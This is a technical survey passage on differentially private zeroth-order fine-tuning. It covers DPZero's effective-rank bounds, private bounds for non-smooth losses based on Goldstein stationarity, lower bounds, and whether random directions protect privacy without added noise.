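No finite bound B on |F| is certain to hold, because Gaussian noise can move the parameters arbitrarily far and the cross-entropy loss of a language model has no upper limit. However, B appears only inside a logarithm in the theorem's bound, so even a very large value would change that bound little.

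### Nearly the same error, but more steps

The table compares the methods with DP-GD, the version of DP-SGD that uses the whole dataset at every step. The table omits the constants of the loss and the logarithms of the privacy parameters.

| Method | Error for any smooth loss | Error with effective rank r | Steps with effective rank r |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPGD-0th | d√d/(nε) | d√r/(nε) | nε√r/d |
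| DPZero | (log d)√d/(nε) | (log d)√r/(nε) | nε√r |
| DP-GD | √d/(nε) | √r/(nε) | nε/√r |

Zhang and colleagues state the low-rank rate for DP-GD without proof, but the proof is short. Setting C = L ensures that no gradients are clipped. With α = 1/ℓ, the expected loss after one noisy step is then at most F(x) − (α/2)‖∇F(x)‖² + (ℓα²/2)rσ². This is the standard inequality with r in place of d, and balancing the errors as before gives the rate √r/(nε).

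A private method that uses only loss values can match the error bound of private gradient descent up to logarithmic factors. It needs about r times as many steps, because each step must be about r times shorter. The privacy error depends only on the product αT, so the extra steps do not increase it.

With n = 1,000, ε = 2, δ = 10⁻⁵ and r = 20, the theorem sets the number of DPZero steps at about 700, while DP-GD would take about 130. If r were instead equal to d, a model with 355 million parameters would need about 2.7 million DPZero steps. In their RoBERTa-large experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran DPZero for 10,000 steps and first-order training for 1,000, which they regard as consistent with the theory. However, they fixed both step counts in advance, so the tenfold ratio does not measure r.

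Private first-order methods that use momentum or variance reduction still have smaller error bounds than DP-GD, and Zhang and colleagues leave the use of these techniques in DPZero to future work.

### When a small gradient implies a small loss

A small gradient does not by itself mean a low loss. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, or PL condition, closes this gap by requiring

‖∇F(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(x) − F*)

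for some μ > 0 and every x. Every point with zero gradient is then a global minimum, although the loss need not be convex.

Under this condition, the distance to the minimum loss shrinks by a constant factor at each step until noise dominates. DPZero's final model then has an expected excess loss of order

r log(e + ε/δ) / (μn²ε²)

apart from other logarithms and a factor that includes the condition number κ = ℓ/μ. For DPGD-0th, r becomes rd² in this expression, or d³ without the low-rank assumption. These dependences on dimension and sample size are the squares of those in the table. The number of steps is of order κr for both methods when the effective rank is low, and it grows only logarithmically with the size of the dataset.

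The PL condition is a strong requirement for a neural network, particularly over the whole parameter space. It gives a guarantee about the loss itself, but it requires assuming another property that has not been measured.

### A test on quadratic losses

Zhang and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on r using a loss whose Hessian they could choose:

F(x) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (x − xᵢ)ᵀA(x − xᵢ)

Each coordinate of each data point xᵢ came from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The matrix A was diagonal, with one of three eigenvalue patterns. The training set had 10,000 points, the privacy parameters were ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and the dimension ranged from 20 to 2,000. The reported result for each method and dimension is the smallest gradient norm found in a search over the step size, the clipping threshold and the number of steps, which ranged from 10 to 5,120.

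The last column of this table gives the typical length of one example's gradient at the minimum, which follows from the distribution of the data.

| i-th eigenvalue of A | r at d = 20 | r at d = 2,000 | Gradient length, from d = 20 to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2,000 | 4.5 to 45 |
| 1/√i | 7.6 | 88 | 1.9 to 2.9 |
| 1/i | 3.6 | 8.2 | 1.26 to 1.28 |

With equal eigenvalues, all three methods performed worse as the dimension grew. With eigenvalues 1/i, the errors of DP-GD and DPZero hardly changed with dimension, and DPZero matched DP-GD. DPGD-0th depended strongly on dimension regardless of the effective rank, as Theorem 2 predicts. Its error eventually levelled off because the recommended number of steps falls below one in high dimensions, where the only theoretical guarantee is the Lipschitz bound.

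The experiment supports the theory, but it changes gradient length as well as effective rank. In the equal-eigenvalue case, individual gradients become ten times longer as the dimension rises from 20 to 2,000, and longer gradients need a higher clipping threshold and so more noise. In the 1/i case, their length hardly changes, so part of the difference between the two cases comes from gradient length rather than r. A quadratic loss also has the same Hessian everywhere, which guarantees that the fixed matrix H exists. Its existence is much less certain for a neural network.

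### Other bounds without an explicit dimension

Malladi and colleagues' analysis of MeZO uses a weaker, local assumption. A matrix H must bound the Hessian from above only within the longest distance that one step can cover from the current parameters, and H may change from step to step. They prove that if H has effective rank at most r, zeroth-order SGD with K directions per step progresses more slowly than SGD by a factor of order r/K. Under the PL condition and a bound on the variance of the batch gradients, the total number of steps grows by a factor of order r/K + 1. These results don't include privacy noise.

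Yue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency*, define a family of effective dimensions

ED_a = sup_x Σᵢ σᵢ(∇²f(x))^a

where σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the Hessian, or the absolute value of its i-th eigenvalue. With a = 1, this is the largest total curvature at any single point. For strongly convex quadratic losses, they prove that the standard zeroth-order method needs a number of evaluations proportional to ED₁/σ_d instead of dℓ/σ_d. For linear regression on data vectors of bounded length, ED₁ is bounded in every dimension.

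Their results for general losses still contain d. To come within η of the minimum of a smooth convex loss, their accelerated method needs on the order of

ED_{1/2} η^(−1/2) + d η^(−2/7)

evaluations, apart from logarithms, if the Hessian also changes smoothly. Yue and colleagues call the leading term independent of dimension. But with eigenvalues ℓ/i and 355 million parameters, ED_{1/2} is about 37,700√ℓ. If ℓ and the other constants are near 1, the term containing d is then the larger one until η falls below about 10⁻¹⁸. In practice, this bound would therefore still grow in proportion to d.

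Similar results exist for private first-order training. In *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020) studied generalised linear models, in which an example's loss depends on the parameters only through their inner product with the example's feature vector. All gradients then lie in the span of the feature vectors, and noise perpendicular to that span does not change predictions on the training data. For convex losses, the excess training loss is of order √k/(nε), ignoring logarithms, where k is the rank of the feature matrix and is at most n.

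For smooth non-convex losses with the same structure, Song and colleagues also state a bound of order √k/(nε) on the gradient norm. Zhang and colleagues cite this bound as applying to the squared gradient norm, which is what the standard argument gives. The squared version is a weaker claim when the bound is below 1. Theorem 3 covers smooth models of this type as a special case, because a matrix H built from the feature vectors has effective rank at most k.

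Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, allow gradients to extend in all d directions, provided that most directions contribute little. Their condition, restricted Lipschitz continuity, requires that for each k there be a k-dimensional subspace outside which the gradient of the average loss never exceeds a length G_k. If each example's loss is convex and G_k falls at least as fast as G₀/k^c for some c > 1/2, then DP-SGD's excess loss is of order

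(√log(1/δ) / (nε))^(2c/(1 + 2c))

which does not contain d. Faster decay brings the exponent closer to 1. The number of single-example steps in the theorem is of order n² + d log² d, however, so the computing time can still depend on dimension even though the error does not.

*Dimension Independent Generalization of DP-SGD for Overparameterized Smooth Convex Optimization* (Ma, Marinov and Zhang, 2022) proves an excess error bound on new data of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, for certain smooth convex problems with a privacy parameter of order n^(−1/4). Theorem 3 covers non-convex losses, but it bounds only the gradient of the training loss, and Zhang and colleagues leave guarantees for new data to future work.

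### Whether fine-tuning has a low effective rank

Malladi and colleagues say that measuring the effective rank directly takes too much computation for a large language model on a dataset of reasonable size. They rely instead on earlier studies of smaller networks, in which most eigenvalues of the Hessian were close to zero and a few were much larger. They treat the number of these outliers as an upper limit on the effective rank, but this holds only if the remaining eigenvalues add up to almost nothing. For example, if one eigenvalue equals ℓ and each of the other 355 million equals a millionth of ℓ, there is one outlier but the effective rank r is about 356.

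Papers often quote an "intrinsic dimension" of 200 for RoBERTa, but this is a different quantity from effective rank. It comes from experiments by Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer, who trained only a few hundred coordinates in a random subspace of the parameters and still recovered most of the benefit of full fine-tuning. Their result shows that the subspace contains a good solution. Effective rank depends on the total curvature across all directions, including those outside the subspace, and DPZero's noise reaches all of them. A small intrinsic dimension makes a low effective rank r more plausible but does not determine its value.

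Li and colleagues found that gradients during private fine-tuning of language models lay mostly in a few principal components. If the gradients at all points lay exactly in one k-dimensional subspace, the Hessian would have rank at most k. But a gradient component can be small everywhere and still change rapidly from point to point, which means high curvature. The finding that gradients are mostly low-dimensional therefore does not establish that the Hessian has low effective rank.

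Training speed provides indirect evidence of a low effective rank. Malladi and colleagues found that MeZO converged at similar rates whether it trained all of a model's parameters or only the far smaller sets used by LoRA and prefix-tuning, which trains a few added vectors at the start of the input. If the number of steps were proportional to d, training fewer parameters should have taken far fewer steps. However, changing which parameters MeZO trains also changes the loss surface.

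These observations concern particular points or training runs, whereas Theorem 3 requires one matrix H that is valid everywhere. The local effective rank can therefore be much smaller than r. Suppose the loss has only one curved direction at any point, with curvature ℓ, but this direction changes during training. The local effective rank is always 1. If training passes through 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, a fixed H must have a trace of at least 1,000ℓ, so r is at least 1,000.

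A local version of the theorem would also have to cover quite a large region. With the theorem's settings for r = 20, n = 1,000, ε = 2 and 355 million parameters, the privacy noise in one step typically moves the model about 1,400L/ℓ, whereas a step of ordinary gradient descent with step size 1/ℓ moves it at most L/ℓ. Measuring curvature only at the current parameters would not show whether the bound holds over such distances.

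### The smoothing parameter and full batches

Theorem 3 requires a far smaller λ than anyone uses. One of its conditions is

λ ≤ (L/(ℓd^(3/2))) · (√(r log(e + ε/δ))/(nε))^(1/2)

For RoBERTa-large with L = ℓ, n = 1,000 and ε = 2, the limit is about 10⁻¹⁴ when r = 20 and about 10⁻¹² when r = d. Zhang and colleagues used 10⁻³. A value as small as 10⁻¹⁴ would not work in 32-bit arithmetic. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so the perturbation would leave many parameters unchanged.

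The condition probably reflects a cautious proof more than a real need for tiny perturbations. The proof allows for an error of ℓλd/2 in each directional difference, or 177,500ℓ at λ = 10⁻³. If H also limited the curvature of each example's loss, the error would average at most ℓλr/2, which is only 0.01ℓ for r = 20. But Theorem 3 assumes low rank only for the average loss, so this smaller estimate does not follow from its assumptions.

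The theorem covers only steps that use the whole dataset, and Zhang and colleagues leave the analysis of random batches to future work. Its guarantee is for the model at a randomly chosen step of the run, while practitioners normally keep the last or best model.

### Lower bounds

Bassily and colleagues' lower bound of order √d/(nε) for private convex training does not contradict a bound that depends on r, because Theorem 3 excludes their hard examples. These examples have linear losses, whose Hessian is zero, so low curvature alone does not remove the dependence on d. A linear loss that is not constant has a minimum only if the parameters must stay in a bounded region, whereas Theorem 3 lets the parameters move freely and requires a finite minimum.

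For unbounded parameters, Song and colleagues proved a lower bound that depends on rank. If ε and δ are sufficiently small, then for any k up to d, every private algorithm has expected excess loss at least of order min(1, k/(nε)) on some dataset with feature rank at most k. The best parameters in their construction have length up to √k, and for that length their upper bound for gradient descent is also of order k/(nε), ignoring a logarithmic factor. Private algorithms for convex generalised linear models therefore cannot avoid the dependence on rank, whether or not they have access to gradients.

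For smooth non-convex losses, there is a gap between DPZero's upper bound and the lower bound from Arora and colleagues. Adding unused parameters to a hard private problem with r parameters leaves it equally hard, so the lower bound still holds with r in place of d. It puts the squared gradient norm at order r/(nε)² or more, while DPZero guarantees at most order √r/(nε), ignoring logarithms. With r = 20, n = 1,000 and ε = 2, the two expressions differ by a factor of more than 400. Some of this gap may therefore come from DPZero or its analysis rather than from the privacy requirement.

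Using only loss values also increases the number of evaluations needed. *An Algorithm with Optimal Dimension-Dependence for Zero-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* shows that, without privacy, a number of evaluations proportional to d is the best possible in the worst case for non-convex stochastic problems, even when the loss is smooth. That worst case allows r = d, so the result is consistent with faster training on losses of low effective rank. The private lower bounds concern only the error, not the number of evaluations, and would be the same for an algorithm with full access to gradients. Together, these results leave open whether a private method must lose some accuracy because it uses only losses, beyond the logarithmic factor in DPZero's bound.

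## Bounds when the loss is not smooth

DPZero's guarantees require a smooth loss, which many neural networks do not have. The common activation function ReLU outputs max(0, z), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. These jumps create kinks in the loss, where its gradient changes abruptly, so no smoothness constant ℓ exists. OPT models use ReLU, while RoBERTa uses GELU, a smooth alternative. Chen, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Methods for Stochastic Nonconvex Nonsmooth Composite Optimization*, point out that even relaxed versions of smoothness exclude regularised ReLU networks. Later analyses of private zeroth-order training still assume smoothness, including those by Gong and Li and in *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025).

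Zhang, Tran and Cutkosky (2024), in *Private Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, proved the first bound for private non-convex training that does not assume a smooth loss. Their bound grows as d^(3/2), but it uses a different measure of success from the bounds for smooth losses and covers a harder problem.

### Why a small gradient is the wrong target

The function |x| has slope −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. An optimiser can come within a millionth of the minimum and still measure a gradient of length 1, so the gradient norm does not indicate how close the optimiser is to the minimum.

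At a kink, the Clarke subdifferential replaces the gradient. It is the set of all weighted averages of the limits of gradients at nearby points. For |x| at zero, this set is the interval from −1 to 1, which contains 0, so the minimum counts as stationary. But Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can find a nearly stationary point of this kind in finite time for every Lipschitz loss. Kornowski (2026) notes in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* that even getting close to one can take a number of steps exponential in d.

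### Goldstein stationary points

Theorists therefore use a weaker target, based on a 1977 idea of Allen Goldstein. A point x is (δ, ε)-Goldstein stationary if some weighted average of the gradients within distance δ of x has length at most ε:

‖Σᵢ wᵢ∇F(yᵢ)‖ ≤ ε, with ‖yᵢ − x‖ ≤ δ, wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

In these bounds, δ is a distance, ε is a gradient length, and ρ is the privacy parameter.

For |x| with δ = 0.1, the points within δ of x = 0.05 run from −0.05 to 0.15. The slope is −1 at some of these points and +1 at others. These slopes average to zero with equal weights, so x = 0.05 is stationary even for ε = 0. Around x = 0.2, every slope is +1, so the point is not stationary for any ε below 1. For such ε, the stationary points of |x| are exactly those within δ of the minimum. As with ordinary gradients, however, points near a maximum can also be stationary, so the same points are stationary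 for −|x|.

For an ℓ-smooth loss, a Goldstein stationary point also has a small gradient. *Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) gives the bound ‖∇F(x)‖ ≤ ε + ℓδ, which holds because gradients at points within distance δ of x differ from ∇F(x) by at most ℓδ. With δ = ε/ℓ, the gradient norm is at most 2ε.

The definition also leads to a finite running time. If x is not (δ, ε)-stationary, some step of length δ lowers the loss by at least δε. Let Φ be the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. At most Φ/(δε) such steps are possible, and finding each one takes on the order of L²/ε² gradients. The total is of order

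ΦL²/(δε³)

which does not depend on d. Kornowski proved that essentially no first-order method in use can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even with exact gradients.

*Dimension-Free Decentralized Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* (2026) reports that the non-private rate for methods that use only loss values improved from d^(3/2)/(δε⁴) to d^(3/2)/(δε³) and then to the optimal d/(δε³).

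### The private bound

Zhang, Tran and Cutkosky's algorithm uses each example in only one step. Up to constants and logarithms, and for δ no larger than Φ/L, it finds a (δ, ε)-stationary point if the number of examples is at least of order

dΦL²/(δε³) + d^(3/2)ΦL/(ρδε²)

The theorem formally requires a differentiable loss, but the loss may bend arbitrarily sharply.

The privacy level ρ comes from Rényi differential privacy, which limits a family of distances between the output distributions on neighbouring datasets. A single release has privacy level ρ when it includes Gaussian noise with standard deviation equal to the sensitivity divided by ρ. A smaller ρ means stronger privacy. By the standard conversion, ρ = 0.4 implies (2, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy.

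The first term in the bound is for zeroth-order training without privacy, and privacy adds the second. The second divided by the first is √d·ε/(ρL), so with L = 1, privacy does not change the order of the bound when ρ ≥ √d·ε. Arora and colleagues obtained a bound of order 1/ε³ + √d/(ρε²) for smooth losses with access to gradients, which gives the same condition.

Private training needs about as many examples as non-private training only at very high accuracy. With ρ = 0.4, ε must fall to 0.004L for a model with 10,000 parameters and to about 0.00002L for one with 355 million. Even with the largest allowed δ, the non-private term at those accuracies is about 160 billion examples for the small model and 4 × 10²² for the large one. At the looser target of ε = 0.1L, privacy multiplies the number of examples required by about 25 for the small model and 4,700 for the large one.

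### The four parts of the algorithm

Cutkosky and colleagues introduced online-to-non-convex conversion in 2023. It treats the choice of each step as an online learning problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly makes a choice and then learns how good that choice was. The optimiser moves from x to x + Δ and measures the gradient at a random point on the segment between them. On average, the product of that gradient and Δ exactly equals the change in the loss, even when the loss is not smooth.

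Training proceeds in rounds of T steps. Each step has length at most δ/T, so all the points in a round lie within δ of their average. Online learning guarantees that the chosen steps do almost as well as the best fixed step in hindsight, which points opposite to the sum of the round's gradients. If that sum is large, the loss must fall substantially. This cannot happen in every round, so the average point of a randomly chosen round is Goldstein stationary in expectation. Earlier methods applied smooth optimisation to a smoothed loss, which added a factor of √d because the smoothness constant of that loss can be L√d/δ. The conversion from online learning avoids this factor.

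The algorithm uses randomised smoothing, working on F_δ, the average of the loss F over a ball of radius δ. The gradient of F_δ at a point is an average of gradients of F within distance δ of that point, so a (δ, ε)-stationary point of F_δ is a (2δ, ε)-stationary point of F. The directions here are unit vectors, so δ corresponds to λ√d, which is 18.8 for 355 million parameters and the usual λ = 10⁻³.

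**Separate estimators for the gradient and its change.** The algorithm uses variance reduction to avoid having to hide a gradient estimate of length up to Ld at every step. It estimates the full gradient only at the start of a round, from about T examples. At each later step, it uses one new example to estimate how much the gradient has changed since the previous point. For a unit direction w and consecutive points x and y, this estimate is

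(d/δ)(f(x + δw) − f(y + δw))w

Since x and y are at most 2δ/T apart, the losses at x and y are close, and the estimate has length at most 2dL/T. Both estimators therefore have sensitivity of order dL/T instead of dL.

**The tree mechanism.** The current gradient estimate is the round's first estimate plus all the changes since then, so the algorithm releases a sequence of running sums. Adding independent noise to each change would make the noise variance grow in proportion to the number of steps. The tree mechanism instead adds noise to blocks of steps. With eight steps, the blocks are the eight single steps, the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, the halves 1–4 and 5–8, and the full range 1–8. The sum of the first seven steps combines the blocks 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so it contains three noise terms, while the sum of all eight contains only one. Each example affects only the four blocks that include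 its step. The maximum number of noise terms in a sum and the number of blocks each example affects both grow with the logarithm of T, so the extra noise is only logarithmic.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, these parts give an error of

ΦT/(δM) + L√(d/T) + Ld^(3/2)/(ρT)

where M is the number of examples. The first term is small when there are many rounds, the second comes from the random directions and sampled examples, and the third is the length of the privacy noise. To reduce the last two to ε, T must be at least of order dL²/ε² and d^(3/2)L/(ρε). Substituting these values into M = ΦT/(δε) gives the two terms of the bound.

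Without separate estimators and the tree mechanism, the privacy term would be d^(3/2)/(ρδε³), a factor of 1/ε larger. Privacy would then multiply the non-private requirement by √d/ρ at every accuracy.

### Why it draws d directions per example

One direction per example is enough for an ordinary gradient estimate, because a Lipschitz loss rarely varies much over a high-dimensional sphere. This keeps the variance of order dL² instead of d²L². The argument fails for the estimate of the gradient's change, because without smoothness the difference f(x + δw) − f(y + δw) can vary rapidly with w, even though it is small when x and y are close. The best available bound on the variance with one direction is of order d²L²/T², and averaging d directions reduces it to dL²/T². Zhang, Tran and Cutkosky say that a better analysis might remove the need for d directions, but they do not know of one.

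The requirement makes the algorithm impractical for language models. Each direction takes two loss evaluations, so a model with 355 million parameters needs 710 million forward passes per example. At an optimistic 1,000 passes per second, that would take about eight days. A model with 7 billion parameters would need 14 billion passes per example, which would take more than five months at the same speed. MeZO needs two passes per example, and backpropagation computes an example's whole gradient with roughly the compute of three.

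Human feedback would be even harder to collect. The paper's motivating example is a chat system that learns from users' upvotes and downvotes, where no gradient exists. Each user would have to rate 2d versions of the model.

The algorithm also cannot add noise to only a scalar, as DPZero does, because an estimate built from the d directions can point anywhere in the parameter space. It therefore adds noise to all d coordinates and stores a running gradient estimate as large as the model.

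### Later improvements

Kornowski, Liu and Talwar (2024), in *Improved Sample Complexity for Private Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, reduced the number of examples by a factor of at least √d, to order

√d/(δε³) + d/(ρδε²)

for one pass over the data, leaving out L and Φ. Like DPZero's analysis, theirs replaces a worst-case length with a typical one. Averaging enough directions brings each example's estimate close to its true smoothed gradient, which has length at most L instead of Ld. Much less noise can then hide one example. The averages are occasionally longer, and the failure probability in (ε, δ)-differential privacy covers those cases. The method therefore does not provide the Rényi guarantee. DPZero does not depend on such a probability for its privacy, because it clips every value.

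Their result also corrects the earlier paper's claim that the non-private term must grow at least linearly with d. That claim relied on a lower bound on the number of loss evaluations, not the number of examples, and an algorithm can evaluate the loss on the same example many times.

These savings in data require even more computation. The method needs at least on the order of d² directions per example, which is about 10¹⁷ for a model with 355 million parameters. With gradients, the same number of examples is enough and the number of evaluations falls by a factor of about d², compared with only a factor of d without privacy.

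Making many passes over the data further reduces the number of examples needed, to order d^(3/4)/(ρδ^(1/2)ε^(3/2)) for the training loss. Kornowski and colleagues also proved that, throughout a bounded region, the gradient of the training loss differs by at most about L√(d/n) from that of the population loss, which is the expected loss on new data from the same source. Extending the guarantee to the population loss so requires a further dL²/ε² examples.

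The figures in the table come from these formulas with ε = 0.1L, ρ = 0.4 and δ = Φ/L, without constants or logarithms. A smaller δ would raise most of the figures.

| Method and loss | 10,000 parameters | 355 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Tran and Cutkosky, population loss | 260 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Kornowski and colleagues, one pass, population loss | 2.6 million | 89 billion |
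| Kornowski and colleagues, many passes, training loss | 79,000 | 200 million |
| Kornowski and colleagues, many passes, population loss | 1.1 million | 36 billion |

Further improvement looks possible. Kornowski and colleagues describe an algorithm that needs only order d^(2/3)/(ρδ^(1/3)ε) examples, but it takes exponential time and finds a weaker kind of stationary point. They leave tight lower bounds as an open problem. Kornowski's 2026 lower bound does not settle this question because it concerns the number of gradients needed without privacy.

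All these private bounds assume that each example's loss is L-Lipschitz, but Bao and colleagues measured heavy-tailed directional differences during fine-tuning. Heavy tails can worsen the dependence on dimension even without privacy. *Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise* gives a rate of d/(δε³) when the noise has finite variance and d^(3/2)/(δε⁴) when only its moment of order 1.5 is bounded.

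### Comparing these bounds with the smooth ones

The powers of d in the smooth and non-smooth bounds are not directly comparable, because the bounds answer different questions.

| | DPZero | Zhang, Tran and Cutkosky |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | training | population |
| Assumptions | Lipschitz, smooth, effective rank r | Lipschitz |
| Measure of success | squared gradient norm | Goldstein stationarity |
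| Use of each example | at every step | in one step |
| Examples needed for privacy grow as | √r, with a factor of log d | d^(3/2) |

Effective rank requires a matrix that bounds the second derivatives everywhere, and no such matrix exists for a loss with kinks. Replacing the effective rank r with the dimension d in DPZero's bound gives a dependence of √d, but kinks alone do not explain the remaining gap between √d and d^(3/2).

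A rough calculation shows this. Suppose DPZero uses perturbations of length δ, so that it follows the smoothed training loss F_δ. The curvature of F_δ is at most L√d/δ in each of d directions, so its trace is at most Ld^(3/2)/δ. The tail bound behind DPZero's clipping threshold needs only a Lipschitz loss, so the threshold can stay near L. Balancing the errors as in the smooth case then gives a requirement of order

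√Φ · L^(3/2) d^(3/4) / (ρδ^(1/2)ε²)

examples, ignoring logarithms. This is the same power of d as in Kornowski and colleagues' many-pass bound, with a somewhat worse dependence on ε. The number of steps would be impractical, of order (nρ)², because the variance of the estimate no longer shrinks with the gradient. But the calculation suggests that about half of the exponent 3/2 comes from using each example once and from the worst-case sensitivity.

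Even the d^(3/4) dependence assumes worst-case kinks. For the loss L|x₁|, which has a kink in only one direction, the trace of the smoothed loss's Hessian is about 0.8L√d/δ, and the same calculation gives d^(1/4). Neither private method for non-smooth losses uses such structure.

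## Whether random directions protect privacy

Zeroth-order training is random even without privacy noise, because the optimiser draws a new direction at every step. The privacy proofs for DPZero and DP-ZO do not count this randomness as protection, since they assume an observer who knows every direction. Both papers therefore left open whether the added noise is necessary. Gupta, Razaviyayn and Sharan (2025) proved that no general guarantee is possible without it in *On the Inherent Privacy of Zeroth Order Projected Gradient Descent*. Later work has looked for narrower benefits, either for objectives whose gradients are almost equal or for training that adds noise and releases only the final model.

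### An attack on training without noise

Tang and colleagues measured the leakage with a membership-inference attack, which uses a trained model to infer whether a particular example was in its training data. They planted artificial examples and created a new vocabulary token for each one, which makes the examples easier to detect. The attack's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training example above a random example that was not in the training data. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect attack scores 100%.

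| Privacy level | AUC against DP-ZO | AUC against DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 53.2% | 54.8% |
| ε = 1 | 54.5% | 55.0% |
| ε = 4 | 55.6% | 61.5% |
| ε = 10 | 58.8% | 71.9% |
| No noise | 71.4% | 100% |

When training added no noise, the attack identified the planted examples perfectly after SGD but scored only 71.4% after zeroth-order training. This is about the same as its score against DP-SGD at ε = 10, so the random directions seemed to provide some privacy on their own.

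An attack can only establish a minimum level of leakage, however, because a better attack might find more. Under pure ε-differential privacy, no attack on a single example can have an AUC above e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73.1% at ε = 1 and 98.2% at ε = 4. An AUC of 71.4% therefore rules out a pure guarantee with ε below about 0.9, but it is compatible with any weaker guarantee or none. Against DP-ZO at ε = 4, the attack's AUC is 55.6%, far below the 98.2% limit, so the attack is not a sensitive test of the worst case.

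### A dataset that always gives zero

Gupta and colleagues found two neighbouring datasets that a single noiseless estimate can tell apart with certainty. Each example is a vector ξ of length at most 1, and its loss is

f(x; ξ) = ‖ξ‖ · ‖x‖²

If all n examples are zero vectors, the loss is zero everywhere, so the directional difference and the estimate are zero for every direction u. If one example is replaced with a vector of length 1, the average loss becomes ‖x‖²/n and the estimate becomes (2/n)(u·x)u. Unless x is zero, this estimate is zero only when u is exactly perpendicular to x, which has probability 0.

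The estimate therefore equals zero with probability 1 on one dataset and with probability 0 on its neighbour. Differential privacy would require 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which fails for every finite ε and every δ below 1.

The argument covers one-point, forward-difference and central-difference estimates, averages over any number of directions, and the exact slope u·∇f multiplied by u. Clipping doesn't help, because it leaves zero unchanged and never turns another number into zero. Adding Gaussian noise removes the problem, because the output is then random on both datasets.

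Hiding the intermediate models is not enough to protect privacy either. If training starts from a known point other than zero, training on the all-zero dataset returns the starting model exactly, while training on its neighbour does so with probability 0. This matters for fine-tuning, which usually starts from a published model.

### Starting from a secret random point

A secret random starting point removes that certainty, because an observer can no longer check whether the model has moved. Gupta and colleagues therefore studied training that starts from a point drawn from N(0, s²I) and reveals only the final model. They used linear losses f(x; ξ) = −x·ξ with ‖ξ‖ ≤ L, and kept each parameter between −R and R.

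With all-zero examples, the model's parameters again never change, so the first parameter keeps its initial standard deviation s, apart from the effect of the limits at ±R. If one example instead has L in its first coordinate and zeros elsewhere, each step adds α(L/n)u₁² to the first parameter, where α is the step size. This amount is never negative and averages αL/n, so the parameter drifts upwards.

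The more it drifts, the less the random start can hide. For two-point estimates and sufficiently small δ, Gupta and colleagues proved that (ε, δ)-differential privacy is impossible unless ε exceeds

min(α²L²T^(4/3)/(8n²s²), R²/(2s²)) + ln(√(2π) αL/(192ns))

The main term grows as T^(4/3), faster than the number of steps T, until the drift reaches the boundary at R. This exponent understates the growth because the proof uses only a drift of order T^(2/3), while the average drift is proportional to T. The same argument with half the average drift gives a term that grows as T².

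For example, if the average shift per step is 1% of s, the parameter moves by about 100 standard deviations after 10,000 steps, provided that R is large enough. Anyone who saw that parameter could then tell the two datasets apart. By contrast, when a method adds fresh noise at every step, its privacy loss grows only roughly in proportion to √T.

### From worst cases to ordinary data

Differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so a single pair that violates it disproves a general guarantee. But we can infer little from that pair about how much an ordinary dataset would leak. No language dataset has zero loss at every parameter setting, and the proofs do not rule out some protection for datasets that produce similar gradients.

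For directions on a sphere, however, Wang and Tang showed that the problem goes far beyond zero losses. As λ goes to 0, the estimate for a gradient g is y = (u·g)u. When u has length √d, every possible value of y satisfies

‖y − (d/2)g‖ = (d/2)‖g‖

so y lies on the surface of a sphere that passes through the origin and has its centre at (d/2)g. A different gradient g′ gives a different sphere, and the points that the two surfaces share have probability zero. An observer who sees one estimate can therefore tell any two candidate gradients apart with certainty, however similar they are.

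The observer can also learn about a gradient without candidates to compare. They can recover u from the direction of y, up to a sign that does not matter, and then the slope along u from the length of y. Each estimate therefore provides one exact linear equation that the gradient satisfies.

Wang and Tang demonstrated this with ten computers connected in a ring, each holding one private 8 × 8 image of a handwritten digit. Each computer's loss was half the squared distance between its 64 parameters and its image. The computers repeatedly averaged their parameters with their neighbours' and took a gradient step, while an attacker read every message. The attacker recovered each image after one round when the computers used exact gradients, and recovered the images exactly after 64 rounds, one for each pixel, when they used zeroth-order estimates along directions on a sphere.

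### A guarantee for almost equal gradients

Wang and Tang also proved a positive result for a method that draws u from the whole solid ball instead of its surface and adds no noise. The estimates then fill a solid ball too, so the distributions for two different gradients can overlap. According to their analysis, this change preserves the standard convergence rates of distributed zeroth-order training.

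Their privacy condition concerns the relative gap between the gradients g and g′ of two neighbouring objectives,

χ = 2‖g − g′‖/‖g + g′‖

If χ is below 2 tanh(ε/d), a single estimate is (ε, δ)-differentially private for a δ that shrinks to zero as χ does. This δ must be positive because some estimates are possible for only one of the two gradients.

This result is consistent with the impossibility proof because it covers fewer neighbouring pairs. In Gupta and colleagues' examples, one gradient is zero and the other is not, which makes χ equal to 2. The condition rules this out, since tanh is always below 1. Wang and Tang assume that the gap is small at every setting of the parameters, so the two objectives must have zero gradient at the same points. If the objectives are convex, they must also have the same minimisers, so the guarantee excludes any change to the data that would change the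 best model.

The condition is also very strict in high dimensions. With 355 million parameters and ε = 1, χ must be below 6 × 10⁻⁹, and Wang and Tang's formula gives δ = 10⁻⁵ only when χ is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Replacing one of 1,000 examples would typically change an average gradient by about 0.1% or more.

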